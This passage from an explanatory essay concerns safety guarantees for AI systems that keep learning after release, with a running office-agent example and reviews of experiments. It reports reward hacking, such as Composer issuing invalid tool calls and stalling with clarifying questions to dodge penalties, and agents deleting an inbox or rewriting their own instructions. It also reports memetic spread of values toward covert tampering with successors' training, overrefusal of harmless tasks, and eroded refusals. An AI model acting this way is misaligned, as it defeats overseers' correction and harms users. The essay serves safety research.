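# Continuously learning AI systems and unforeseen failures: what safety can be guaranteed

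## What is a continuously learning system, and what makes a failure an unknown unknown?

A continuously learning system is an AI system whose weights, memory, tools or code keep changing while people use it. Weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts and that determine how the network responds to an input. For most of the history of large language models, developers trained a model, tested it, released it and left its weights alone until a successor was ready, so the public used the same model that the testers had examined. In a continuously learning system, each update, meaning a lasting change made by either the developer or the system itself, produces a system slightly different from any version anyone tested.

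The safety that anyone can guarantee for a continuously learning system depends on how the system changes, what kind of failure is meant, and what counts as a guarantee. An invented example illustrates all three. An engineering firm of forty people runs an office agent, a language model that can take actions through a program as well as answer questions. The agent books meeting rooms, replies to routine mail, and pays suppliers' invoices once somebody has approved them. It learns from its users' corrections and complaints.

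### How systems change after release

In the most familiar form of learning after release, the system saves notes and reads them later, while its weights stay the same. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* describes two such memories in everyday use. OpenAI's ChatGPT retains details about its users, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that searches an agent's past sessions for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, then reorganises the stored memories accordingly. Developers can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first. Dreaming launched in May 2026 as a research preview, and Harvey, which uses such agents for legal work, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests.

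Storing text should count as learning just as fully as updating a model's weights does. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports experiments in which agents with frozen weights kept a memory of verdicts on their work and of later corrections. With the model Mistral Large, their success rate on a single try was 2.6 times that of a comparison system that could only look things up in a fixed store. So knowing that a model's weights never change tells us very little about whether the system changes.

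Some systems also write or rewrite their own tools and procedures. After the tenth request to match invoices to orders, the office agent might write a small script for the job and use it from then on. The startup Noeri sells agents of this sort. It raised $110 million in November 2026, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*. Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* advertises AI that refines its skills and tools while doing real work. This shows that such agents are on sale, but it is little evidence of how many firms rely on them. Researchers have begun to build tests for such changes. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) combines updates to an agent's stored skills with protected tasks, and records which updates the system commits and which it rolls back.

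Changing the weights of a model in service is rarer, but Cursor, which makes a code editor, does it to its programming model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. Cursor releases a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), collects billions of tokens of text from users' interactions with it, and converts the users' reactions into reward signals. It then adjusts all the weights and tests the result. If no significant regression appears, the new checkpoint goes live. The whole process takes about five hours. In a controlled comparison, the model's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. For Tab, a model that suggests code, Cursor reported needing one and a half to two hours to roll out a checkpoint and collect data for the next step.

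Developers can also retrain a system from scratch, which Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, lists among the "hacks" that stand in for continual learning. This is not always practical. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. A model that guides maintenance there has to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones, and industrial machines produce too much data for a manufacturer to store it all and retrain from scratch each time. Methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, although the study analysed real data and did not report on a system in service.

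Weight updates remain uncommon largely because new training can destroy old skills, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Chan considers it less of an issue now, partly because large models have more capacity, but Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points to some evidence that larger language models forget more.

In late 2026, stored memory and periodic retraining are common. At least one commercial product updates its model's weights every few hours, and the developer tests the shared model before releasing it. Systems that write their own tools are also on the market, but the extent of their use is unclear. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that learns about the business and updates every minute. Cursor does far less than that, although it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

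### How far updates can go, and who can read them

For safety, the learning mechanism probably matters less than how much it can change the system and whether anyone can see those changes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls updates unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version extensively tested before release. A bounded system stays within some distance of that version, so the old test results keep part of their value. (This assumes that the distance is relevant to behaviour, which is a considerable assumption for neural networks.) Limiting the size of each update does not bound the total change. If each update can move the system by up to ε, then n updates can move it by up to nε, and with one checkpoint every five hours, n passes 1,700 within a year. To bound the total, the limit has to apply to the system's distance from the tested version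 rather than from the previous checkpoint.

Readability is separate from boundedness. The office agent's notes are sentences, so the office manager can open the file and delete one, and a filter can inspect what the agent is about to retain. A weight update changes a great many numbers at once, and nobody can read in them what the model has learned about invoices. Boundedness and readability both come in degrees, and the same essay says that researchers may be able to interpret some weight updates. Learning that is both unbounded and opaque is a problem because nobody can detect a change in the agent's goals by reading what it has learned, or simply delete the memories that caused the change.

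An agent's notes can cause harm even when people can read them. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how an agent may learn a repair rule from one family of programming tasks and save it in a memory shared by all tasks, after which the rule appears in the instructions for a different kind of work. Suppose something similar happens at the engineering firm. The office manager, tired of confirming the same meeting room every week, tells the agent to stop asking about things that people have already approved, and the agent saves this as a general rule. In March the accountant approves an invoice from the cleaning company. In April the company bills three times as much, and the agent pays without asking.

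Anyone at the firm could have read that note and found it sensible. No test before release could have covered it, because it did not exist yet. Chan points out that evaluations describe a static model at release, that their results may not hold once the model changes, and that current methods cost too much to run continually. Experimenters have measured losses of safety even after benign updates.

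### Known and unknown unknowns

The office agent's rule is a flaw, meaning a property of the system that will cause a failure under some conditions. Paying a changed invoice without approval is a failure mode, or kind of failure, and the April payment is one occurrence of it. A flaw can exist for months without causing a failure, which raises the question of whether anyone could have foreseen this one.

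*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes a hazard as a factor with the potential to cause harm. The risk from a hazard is its prevalence multiplied by exposure to it and by its harmful effect. For example, a wet floor is a hazard, and a warning sign lowers the risk if people heed it, even though the floor stays wet. A table in the paper's appendix relates twelve research problems to five hazards: known unknowns, unknown unknowns, emergence (hazards that form only when a system grows or its parts combine), long tails, and adversaries and deception.

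A known unknown is a hazard that somebody has identified but understands incompletely. Invoice fraud is one at the firm, where the accountant watches for it but cannot predict when it will happen or how much it will cost. An unknown unknown is a hazard that nobody has identified and whose properties are also unknown. The over-broad rule was an unknown unknown until April, because nobody responsible for the agent had thought of it, so nobody had written a test or a rule against it.

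A novel failure is an unknown unknown only until someone detects it, after which, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, it can become a known unknown. Nobody can therefore point to a current unknown unknown in their own system, only to former ones. A list of identified hazards also covers only what was known when it was written. If neither a system nor its surroundings change, detection can only reduce the number of unidentified hazards. A continuously learning system may gain new ones with any update, and if it is open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing things its observers find new and can learn from, it may never run out of them.

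Some protection is still possible against hazards nobody has identified. Eight of the twelve problems in the table, including anomaly detection, have a tick under unknown unknowns, which means that work on them directly reduces vulnerability or exposure to such hazards. An alarm that goes off at any invoice far above the usual amount would have caught the April payment, even if its designer had never imagined an agent with an over-broad rule.

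An unforeseen failure is different from a rare one. Hendrycks and colleagues list long tails, meaning unusual or extreme events, as a separate hazard, and one of their examples is a stop sign that a traffic officer holds upside down. Few drivers ever see one, but once an engineer has described it, a team can test for it and estimate how often it happens. An unforeseen failure may be frequent. The agent's rule, for example, would misfire every time a repeat invoice changed. No one can assign a probability to an unknown unknown because no one has described it, which makes it close to what economists call Knightian uncertainty.

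The label also depends on what the observer knows. The same appendix describes the 1987 stock market crash as a known unknown to a prescient few and an unknown unknown to almost everyone else. Later schemes define the term differently. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) counts as unknown unknowns the risks that people neither are aware of nor understand. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) is stricter and reserves the term for behaviour with no prior indication. It classes risks that other fields have documented but AI testers have overlooked as "unknown knowns".

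The looser reading, which counts a failure as an unknown unknown if nobody responsible for the system had identified the hazard, seems better for judging a guarantee. An auditor elsewhere who could have predicted the April payment was no help to the engineering firm. Future of Life Institute's *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds* instead applies the term to aspects of the world that the agent does not model. If the accountant knows that the firm will change banks in June but nobody has told the agent, the hazard is an unknown unknown only in this second sense, because the firm knows about it and the agent can't take it into account.

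### What a guarantee consists of

A safety guarantee has four parts: the property that it promises, the assumptions under which the promise holds, the probability with which it holds, and the period it covers. In symbols, with φ for the property, A for the assumptions, δ for the permitted chance of failure and T for the end of the period:

P(φ holds at every moment from 0 to T, given A) ≥ 1 − δ

The firm might have a guarantee that the agent pays no supplier more than €500 without a person's approval (φ). It would hold with certainty (δ = 0) until the end of the year (T), provided that every payment goes through the accounting program and only staff can approve payments there (A). A complete guarantee would rule out every harmful failure in all circumstances, with certainty and for good. A partial guarantee is a proven claim with stated limits, which may concern the assumptions, the probability,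 the period or the class of failures. The €500 guarantee is partial in several of these ways but would still be useful.

Leaving out one of the parts can make a guarantee look much stronger than it is. For example, if each payment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure over 10,000 independent payments is about 63%.

The assumptions cause more trouble. By elementary probability, the total chance that φ fails is at most δ plus the chance that A is false. A proof can reduce δ to zero, but it doesn't change the chance that A is false, and unknown unknowns can make A false. Suppose the agent writes itself a tool that orders supplies from a web shop with the firm's saved card. The money no longer goes through the accounting program, so the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the firm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes safety assurance as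 always beginning with scoping the system and its context and identifying the hazards. A system that builds its own tools can change that scope after the engineers have finished this work.

### Find-and-fix

Developers also rely on find-and-fix, a practice that involves no proof. It has four steps: a failure occurs while the system is running, somebody notices it, somebody traces it to a flaw, and somebody corrects the flaw. At the firm, the accountant notices the April payment on the bank statement, traces it to the agent's note and edits the note so that it applies only to meeting rooms.

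Jackson and colleagues describe two real cases from Composer. In the first, the training process originally discarded every example in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so these examples could never bring a negative reward. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor's engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as negative examples. In the second case, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward function did not penalise it for code it had not written. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function. Both flaws lay in the process that produced the updates, so repairing only the current weights would not have removed the cause.

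Jackson and colleagues draw the optimistic lesson that users with work to do are unforgiving, so each attempt to game the reward in effect becomes a bug report. That is fair for failures that users notice, but a clarifying question that games the reward can easily pass for good manners. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes a related difficulty, that a team may have no grounds for confidence that it can monitor a released system for novel attacks. The remaining doubt calls for a risk assessment, which is hard to carry out convincingly when nobody has identified the hazard. At the engineering firm, the accountant noticed the April payment because the amount had tripled. If the cleaning company had raised its price by four per cent, the agent would still have paid without asking, and probably nobody would have checked.

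## Why does open-ended learning keep producing new kinds of failure?

A continuously learning system can develop new flaws while people are removing old ones. If the set of flaws never grew, people would eventually find and fix them all. The argument that some systems may never stop developing new flaws starts from open-endedness.

### A list that cannot stay complete

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be game strategies, programs or scientific results. The observer uses everything seen up to time t to predict the artifact that will appear at a later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction and E for its average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if two conditions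 hold:

Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that, for an observer who stopped watching at time t, there is always a later artifact that is even less predictable. Learnability means that the longer the observer watches, the easier any given future artifact is to predict. A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition, because once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, nothing new remains. If somebody keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new distribution, novelty continues but learnability fails, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

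Now suppose that a safety team writes down every failure mode it can think of at time t. The list rests on what the team has seen by then, and the system goes on producing things that this knowledge predicts less and less well. Sooner or later it will do something the team did not have in mind. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, build their case for putting safety before deployment on this point. They treat safety as a property that can lapse, and define the estimated risk of an artifact A as

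R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

where h(A) is the harm it does and M_t is what the observer has learned by time t. Certification fails over time if one artifact has an estimated risk below the acceptable threshold ε and a later one has an estimated risk above it.

The formula misses the worst case, an unknown unknown, though Sheth and colleagues clearly have such cases in mind. Both estimates use M_t, so an observer who did the calculation at time t would already know that the later artifact was too dangerous, which makes it a known unknown. With an unknown unknown, R_t(A) stays below ε even though the real expected harm exceeds ε.

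It is also uncertain how many real systems are strictly open-ended. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, and estimate that it stayed open-ended for about a month of training before novelty began to level off. They argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended to anyone who can model that dataset, though they grant that retraining on new data complicates this. Sheth and colleagues place agents with lasting memory somewhere between static and fully open-ended systems. For a one-year guarantee, we only need to ask whether the system will keep surprising its overseers during that year. Prediction errors of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on would also satisfy the novelty condition, even though later artifacts are hardly more surprising than earlier ones.

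### From novelty to danger

The definition of open-endedness does not mention harm. Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, because in training it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. Its only outputs were moves on a board. If every artifact A is harmless, so that h(A) = 0, a system can stay novel and learnable forever without endangering anyone. Sheth and colleagues similarly concede that a failure of alignment, the agreement between a system's conduct and human values, "is not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", since the derivation also requires a standard of human values.

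New behaviour is dangerous only if some of it can do harm that the existing list doesn't cover. Whether the list covers it depends on whether the list describes causes or outcomes. A list of causes (an over-broad note, a gamed reward, a faulty script) can never be complete for an open-ended system, because the system can always reach the same bad result by a new route. A list of outcomes is more reliable. "Money leaves the account without a person's approval" covers countless causes, including those nobody has imagined, which is why the firm's €500 limit works. As long as the agent's reach stays fixed, a list of harmful outcomes might be close to complete however inventive the agent becomes.

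A list of harmful outcomes can still fail in two ways. The agent may become able to cause outcomes that aren't on the list, as it did when it wrote a tool that could spend money through a web shop. Some outcomes are also hard to define. For example, nobody can write an exact test for whether an email misleads a supplier. New outputs therefore probably do bring new kinds of danger when an agent can write code, send messages and acquire tools, though this isn't true in general.

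Sheth and colleagues cite two incidents with OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents. In one, a user had told an agent to confirm before acting on their email. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software that condensed it discarded this instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely. The user had foreseen the harm but not its cause. In the other incident, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and people noticed the drift only two weeks later. Neither agent was open-ended in the formal sense, and both accounts are second-hand reports of single cases, but they show that unforeseen failures can have ordinary causes.

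### How learning on the job creates new failures

Open-endedness explains why new failures might keep appearing, but not where a particular failure comes from. The simplest source is a situation that the tests never covered. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the reasons why agents need safety properties that hold beyond their training data. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how well current agents cope with such situations. They took computer tasks that a model could already solve, identified an assumption behind the solution, and broke it without telling the agent. For example, a folder that the agent expected to write to might now be read-only. The goal stayed the same, and the researchers kept only changes that GPT-5.5 had overcome at least once.

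On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 97.0% of the originals and 74.5% of the altered versions. The average for seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Telling the agents what had changed recovered a substantial part of the loss, so much of the difficulty was working out what was wrong. Agents often saw evidence of the change but didn't diagnose it, and the weaker ones tended to repeat the approach that had just failed. The agents only failed to finish tasks, which is much less serious than doing damage. However, every change in the test had a known solution, which is not guaranteed in the real world.

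Memory widens the gap between testing and real use. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that testers can fill an agent's memory with as much invented material as it would gather in use, but they can hardly imitate the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work.

The developer also loses control over what the agent learns from. Before release, a developer can remove exercises that reward bad behaviour and add ones that teach good behaviour. After release, the agent learns from its job and moves towards whatever scores well there. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to how people can become less honest about their time when their employers reward billable hours. It also mentions an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs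 of AI writing. Such lessons may also affect how the agent behaves elsewhere. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated settings, and the triggers are often unexpected. Filtering the training material helps less than it does before release, because an attacker can feed a learning agent one harmless-looking example at a time. The essay suggests briefly training the updated model in good character each day before it returns to work.

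An agent might also change its goals by reflecting on them. Suppose the office agent aims both to spare the staff trouble and to protect the firm's money, and these aims conflict whenever an approval takes a day. The agent could resolve the conflict by ranking one aim above the other, and if it saved that ranking, it would apply it to later decisions too. The essay uses the AI researcher Richard Ngo's term "value systematisation" for the process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Utilitarians, for instance, start from much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. The result may be admirable, such as concern for animals, or atrocious, such as an extreme utilitarian's support for mass killing to end suffering.

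A change in beliefs about the world can have the same effect. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, and inferred that it was incoherent to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about other people's. An AI that valued conscious beings and then stopped believing in consciousness would have to revise its values in a similar way, with no guarantee that people would like the result.

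The essay acknowledges that several researchers disagree about whether agents will question their goals. An agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether it is worth reaching, and developers may build agents that do not question their instructions. The essay argues that planning already involves asking whether a subgoal is worthwhile, so agents will have the habit of questioning goals. It concedes that it is less obvious whether they would also question their highest aims. Such questioning can now have lasting consequences because a learning agent can keep its conclusions, whereas a chatbot without memory lost them when the conversation ended.

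Open-ended learning can also spread failures between copies of an agent. If many copies share a memory, the note "stop asking about things that people have already approved" could spread from one firm to hundreds. Goals might spread in the same way. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from Redwood Research, imagines an AI that occasionally cares about the welfare of AI systems and leaves a note about it for later copies, in a memory that people cannot read. The value grows stronger with repetition until it might motivate the system to tamper secretly with the training of its successors. A wish for long-term influence is especially likely to spread because, unlike most values, it gives a copy a reason to influence other copies. Readable memory makes such spread easier to notice, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* observes that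 text files are also easier to copy than weights, so an agent could reproduce its personality elsewhere without stealing the model.

These mechanisms might compound. According to *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the introduction to the 2026 series in which the essay appeared, an agent could pick up a bad goal from its work, broaden it through reflection and then spread it to other copies. Current models are very weak continual learners, according to the same introduction, so most of this is reasoned forecast. The evidence is strongest for unfamiliar situations and badly chosen training material, which tend to produce known kinds of failure in new settings. Reflection seems most likely to produce a kind of failure that nobody has anticipated, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Experiments on agents that learn from experience have begun to test parts of this account.

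### Uncertainty without probabilities

A developer may be unable to estimate the probability of an unforeseen failure. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that some uncertainty cannot be measured. He reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, such as the chance that a delivery van will break down. The kind that nobody can measure is called Knightian uncertainty. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a remark by the economists John Kay and Mervyn King that to identify the probability of inventing the wheel is already to invent it. *Creative evolution in economics* (Devereaux, Koppl and Kauffman, 2023) develops the idea further, starting from the premise that nobody can list in advance what an economy may come to contain.

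Milton Friedman rejected the distinction, holding that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Someone can assign 2% to "a failure that I haven't thought of", but this doesn't help them choose a precaution. If the system keeps changing, its past record is also a poor basis for checking the estimate.

Lehman and colleagues argue that machine learning largely leaves Knightian uncertainty out of its mathematics. Their main target is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The usual formulation assumes that the system will work in the same world it trained in. It also multiplies a reward or penalty t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its size. Researchers have relaxed these assumptions in many ways, but somebody still has to specify how the world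 may vary. For instance, researchers who train a system on many tasks so that it "learns to learn" still have to choose the range of tasks.

Generalising from past examples does not always help either. A neural network that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by their size and thickness might classify a new species as edible because it resembles the edible ones. A sensible forager would leave the mushroom alone because it is new.

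Lehman and colleagues contrast this with biological evolution, which has no theory of risk yet produces animals that can cope with places their ancestors never saw. In the 1980s, for example, zebra mussels crossed from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and outcompeted native species. Their explanation is that evolution diversifies and filters. Lineages keep branching into different ways of living, each in effect a bet on what the future will be like. Any part of an organism can change, including the way it learns. Each adaptation also creates a new situation for other species, and over long periods only lineages that withstand such surprises persist. In machine learning, by contrast, developers mostly collect the situations they can think of, train one system on them and deploy it.

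This is a persuasive description of evolution, but it offers limited comfort to anyone who relies on a particular system, because evolution filters by extinction. Trilobites flourished for more than 200 million years before better-adapted predators helped drive them into decline. Life as a whole has proved robust, but most species have died out, and people tend to notice the survivors, such as the mussels that survived the voyage. The engineering firm has one office agent and one bank account, so it gains little if other firms' agents do better. Evolution is also a source of the surprises that species must survive, since each species' adaptations become unforeseen hazards for others. The comparison therefore supports the argument from open-endedness as much as it answers it.

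Lehman and colleagues suggest that developers could do the filtering before release, by training many different versions of a system and discarding those that fail on unusual test cases supplied by people or language models. But this still depends on anticipating which cases to test. Diversity would still be useful, because identical systems fail together. Hundreds of self-driving cars with the same software might all fail on the same day in the same rare weather. Sharing one model and one memory among many users makes commercial sense, but it removes the variety on which evolution's robustness depends.

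### Adaptation as protection

For AI safety, Lehman and colleagues recommend giving up the hope of anticipating every change and building systems that recognise novelty and adapt to it. The best argument against treating open-ended learning mainly as a danger is similar: the world keeps changing even if an AI system doesn't. Suppliers redesign their invoices and criminals invent new frauds, so the list of failure modes for a frozen office agent goes out of date too. On this view, freezing the agent only stops it from learning to handle the new hazards.

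Hughes and colleagues think that some of the problems that may emerge when people and open-ended AI build on each other's discoveries may be unavoidable, yet solvable once they arise. They want safety to be anti-fragile, Nassim Taleb's term for things that grow stronger under shocks. Their definition of open-endedness lends this idea some support, because it requires learnability, which implies that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next. The idea also has experimental support, since agents that Singh and colleagues trained on altered tasks did better both on altered tasks they had not seen and on ordinary ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) likewise argues that open-ended training makes agents more resilient in unfamiliar tasks and with unfamiliar partners. Sheth and colleagues accept this as an important argument for open-ended methods, but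 reply that the same mechanisms can produce failures that are harder to predict.

A similar argument from engineering applies even if the AI itself does not adapt. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in treating safety as a control problem. The controller is the whole set of organisations that build, run and regulate a system, and it must compensate for disturbances, including unknown unknowns. Optimising a design for cost or weight pushes it towards the limit of what is safe against known hazards, which leaves it fragile against others. Design is therefore never finished, and the people, tools and alternative designs should remain available so that work can resume when something unexpected happens.

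One of Dietterich's examples shows both the value and the limits of such redesign. Researchers changed how other vehicles behaved in simulated traffic to make a self-driving system fail, which raised collisions by 376%. After one round of retraining on the difficult cases, the system still collided in 17.7% of them. These cases were far harder than normal driving, and further rounds might have helped.

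Adaptation protects people only if somebody notices the failure and everyone concerned survives it. Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new failure mode before it does harm, but states that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. In one experiment, an image classifier trained on six kinds of object was tested on four new kinds. Its internal representation placed some of the new images among the familiar ones, so nothing in that representation marked them as new. Near misses can also go unnoticed. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way of a self-driving car, the car may record that it kept the required two metres and log no problem.

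The harm from a delay in noticing a mistake grows in proportion to the number of copies. Nobody noticed for two weeks that an OpenClaw agent had rewritten its own instructions. If 10,000 copies of an office agent each make the same mistake once a week, a delay that long means the mistake happens 20,000 times. If the developer also updates the model every five hours, as Cursor can, it will have released about 67 more versions in that time, and engineers will have to find out which of them still contain the flaw.

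The firm could survive several wrong payments to the cleaning company, because it can ask for the money back. It can also recover deleted emails if somebody kept a backup. But if a payment bankrupts the firm, the mistake is irreversible. Nobody is left to correct the agent, and the agent may not get another chance to apply any lesson from it. Hughes and colleagues recognise a related danger for society, and call for mechanisms to avoid tipping points such as flash crashes, in which automated trading drives prices down before people can react.

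## What have experiments found when AI agents learn from experience?

Most experiments on learning agents test whether an agent that used to refuse harmful requests starts carrying them out. Researchers usually measure this with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of harmful requests. The attack success rate is the percentage of these requests that the agent carries out, and the refusal rate is the percentage that it declines. Researchers run the same benchmark before and after a period of learning to see whether the agent has become less safe.

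### Misevolution along four routes

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. They looked for it in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps the agent follows to handle a task).

To study changes to weights, the researchers compared published models before and after self-training. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself programming problems and learns from trying to solve them. All four models trained this way, with 7 or 14 billion weights each, became less safe, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers then repeated the training on two of the starting models for 200 steps, testing every ten steps, and saw safety decline gradually. A different agent, which learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures,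 stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. Extra safety training afterwards helped only a little, raising one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%.

Memory had a large effect on safety even though the weights stayed frozen. A programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of software repairs for three rounds and recorded the strategies it learned. When the agent was given those notes, its refusal rate for requests to write malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

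Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a record of earlier actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. Seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, never acted unsafely without the record. With it, they acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, because they repeated whatever had scored well before. In one case, a user had been shot, and the medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the figure measures how models respond to a misleading history, not how often they acquire one.

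The same team did watch one such history develop over 100 simulated rounds of customer service, testing the agent with ten queries after every ten rounds. The agent behaved stably until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This was a single run with few test queries, but it suggests that periodic testing can miss an approaching failure, since the test at round 50 had found no problem.

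To test tool reuse, the researchers used 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task, for example, the agent might write a program to unpack an archive. In the second, it could reuse the program on an archive that might contain a file path leading into protected system files. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, so its own low score is a little suspect. The rates also don't show how much of the danger came from reusing a tool and how much from careless programming in general.

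Agents were even worse at vetting other people's tools. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn the samples into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.28% of the time, rising to 69.0% when the instructions told it to assess the project's safety first. So it could often recognise the danger but usually did not look for it unless told to.

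In the workflow experiment, an optimiser spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to organise programming work, using the model Qwen2.5-72B. The winning procedure was to generate three solutions independently and choose among them. This seemed harmless, but on requests for malicious code the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The choosing step could favour the more detailed solution, which for malware is often the more harmful one. Adding an instruction to consider safety reduced attack success only to 77.5%.

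### What agents learn from harmless tasks

Some of these agents may have had bad luck with their experiences. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this possibility by giving agents only harmless tasks to learn from. The agents worked on websites or in a simulated household and stored lessons in a memory, while their weights stayed fixed. For each new task, the software retrieved the three most relevant lessons and added them to the model's instructions.

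In the first version of the experiment, the agents built up their memories before they faced harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, without and with the memories.

| Model | BrowserART (browser tasks) | Agent-SafetyBench (web tasks) | SafeAgentBench (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
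| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

BrowserART contains only 100 requests, so the rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is six more requests and could by itself be due to chance. But the rate rose in all 21 comparisons, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

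In the second version, the agents added to their memories after each task. Zhao and colleagues tested them every 20 steps in the household setting. The attack success rate rose early and then levelled off, and no model's rate fell back to its starting level. After this kind of learning, the rate was 27.9% for GPT-4o, 36.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 32.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 27.9% for Qwen3-235B and 24.5% for Qwen3-8B.

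In one experiment, a single model, Qwen3-32B, ran for more than 800 steps on web tasks, and its attack success rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%. This suggests that the problem does not go away on its own, at least for this model. But a rise of about three points gives little support to the idea that safety must eventually collapse.

Longer instructions can confuse a model whatever they contain, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra general instructions of the same length. On BrowserART, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 37% originally, 51% with memories from continuous learning and 38% with the extra instructions. The increase evidently came from the content of the memories. Retrieving more memories at once raised the rate, even though each was harmless by itself.

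The most likely explanation is that harmless tasks give an agent no occasion to refuse. If the engineering firm's office agent saves a hundred notes on how to get invoices paid, none of them will describe declining to pay one. Annotators reviewed the cases where memories had made a safe response unsafe. In most, the retrieved lesson described an action or a general procedure, such as opening something and putting an object inside, and the agent applied it where it should have stopped.

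Some of the increase, however, occurred because the agent had mainly learned from its memory how to format its output correctly, so it could complete a task it had previously failed. This was the main cause in 38.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's household cases but only 9.1% of its browser cases. Attack success depends on ability as well as willingness, so an agent that learns anything useful will probably also become better at harmful tasks.

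Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the agents' memories and varied whether it showed the agent refusing, complying or doing both. Attack success rose further when the memories showed the agent complying. Memories of refusing kept it down, but GPT-4o then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had begun to refuse those too.

### Safety training as something a model can forget

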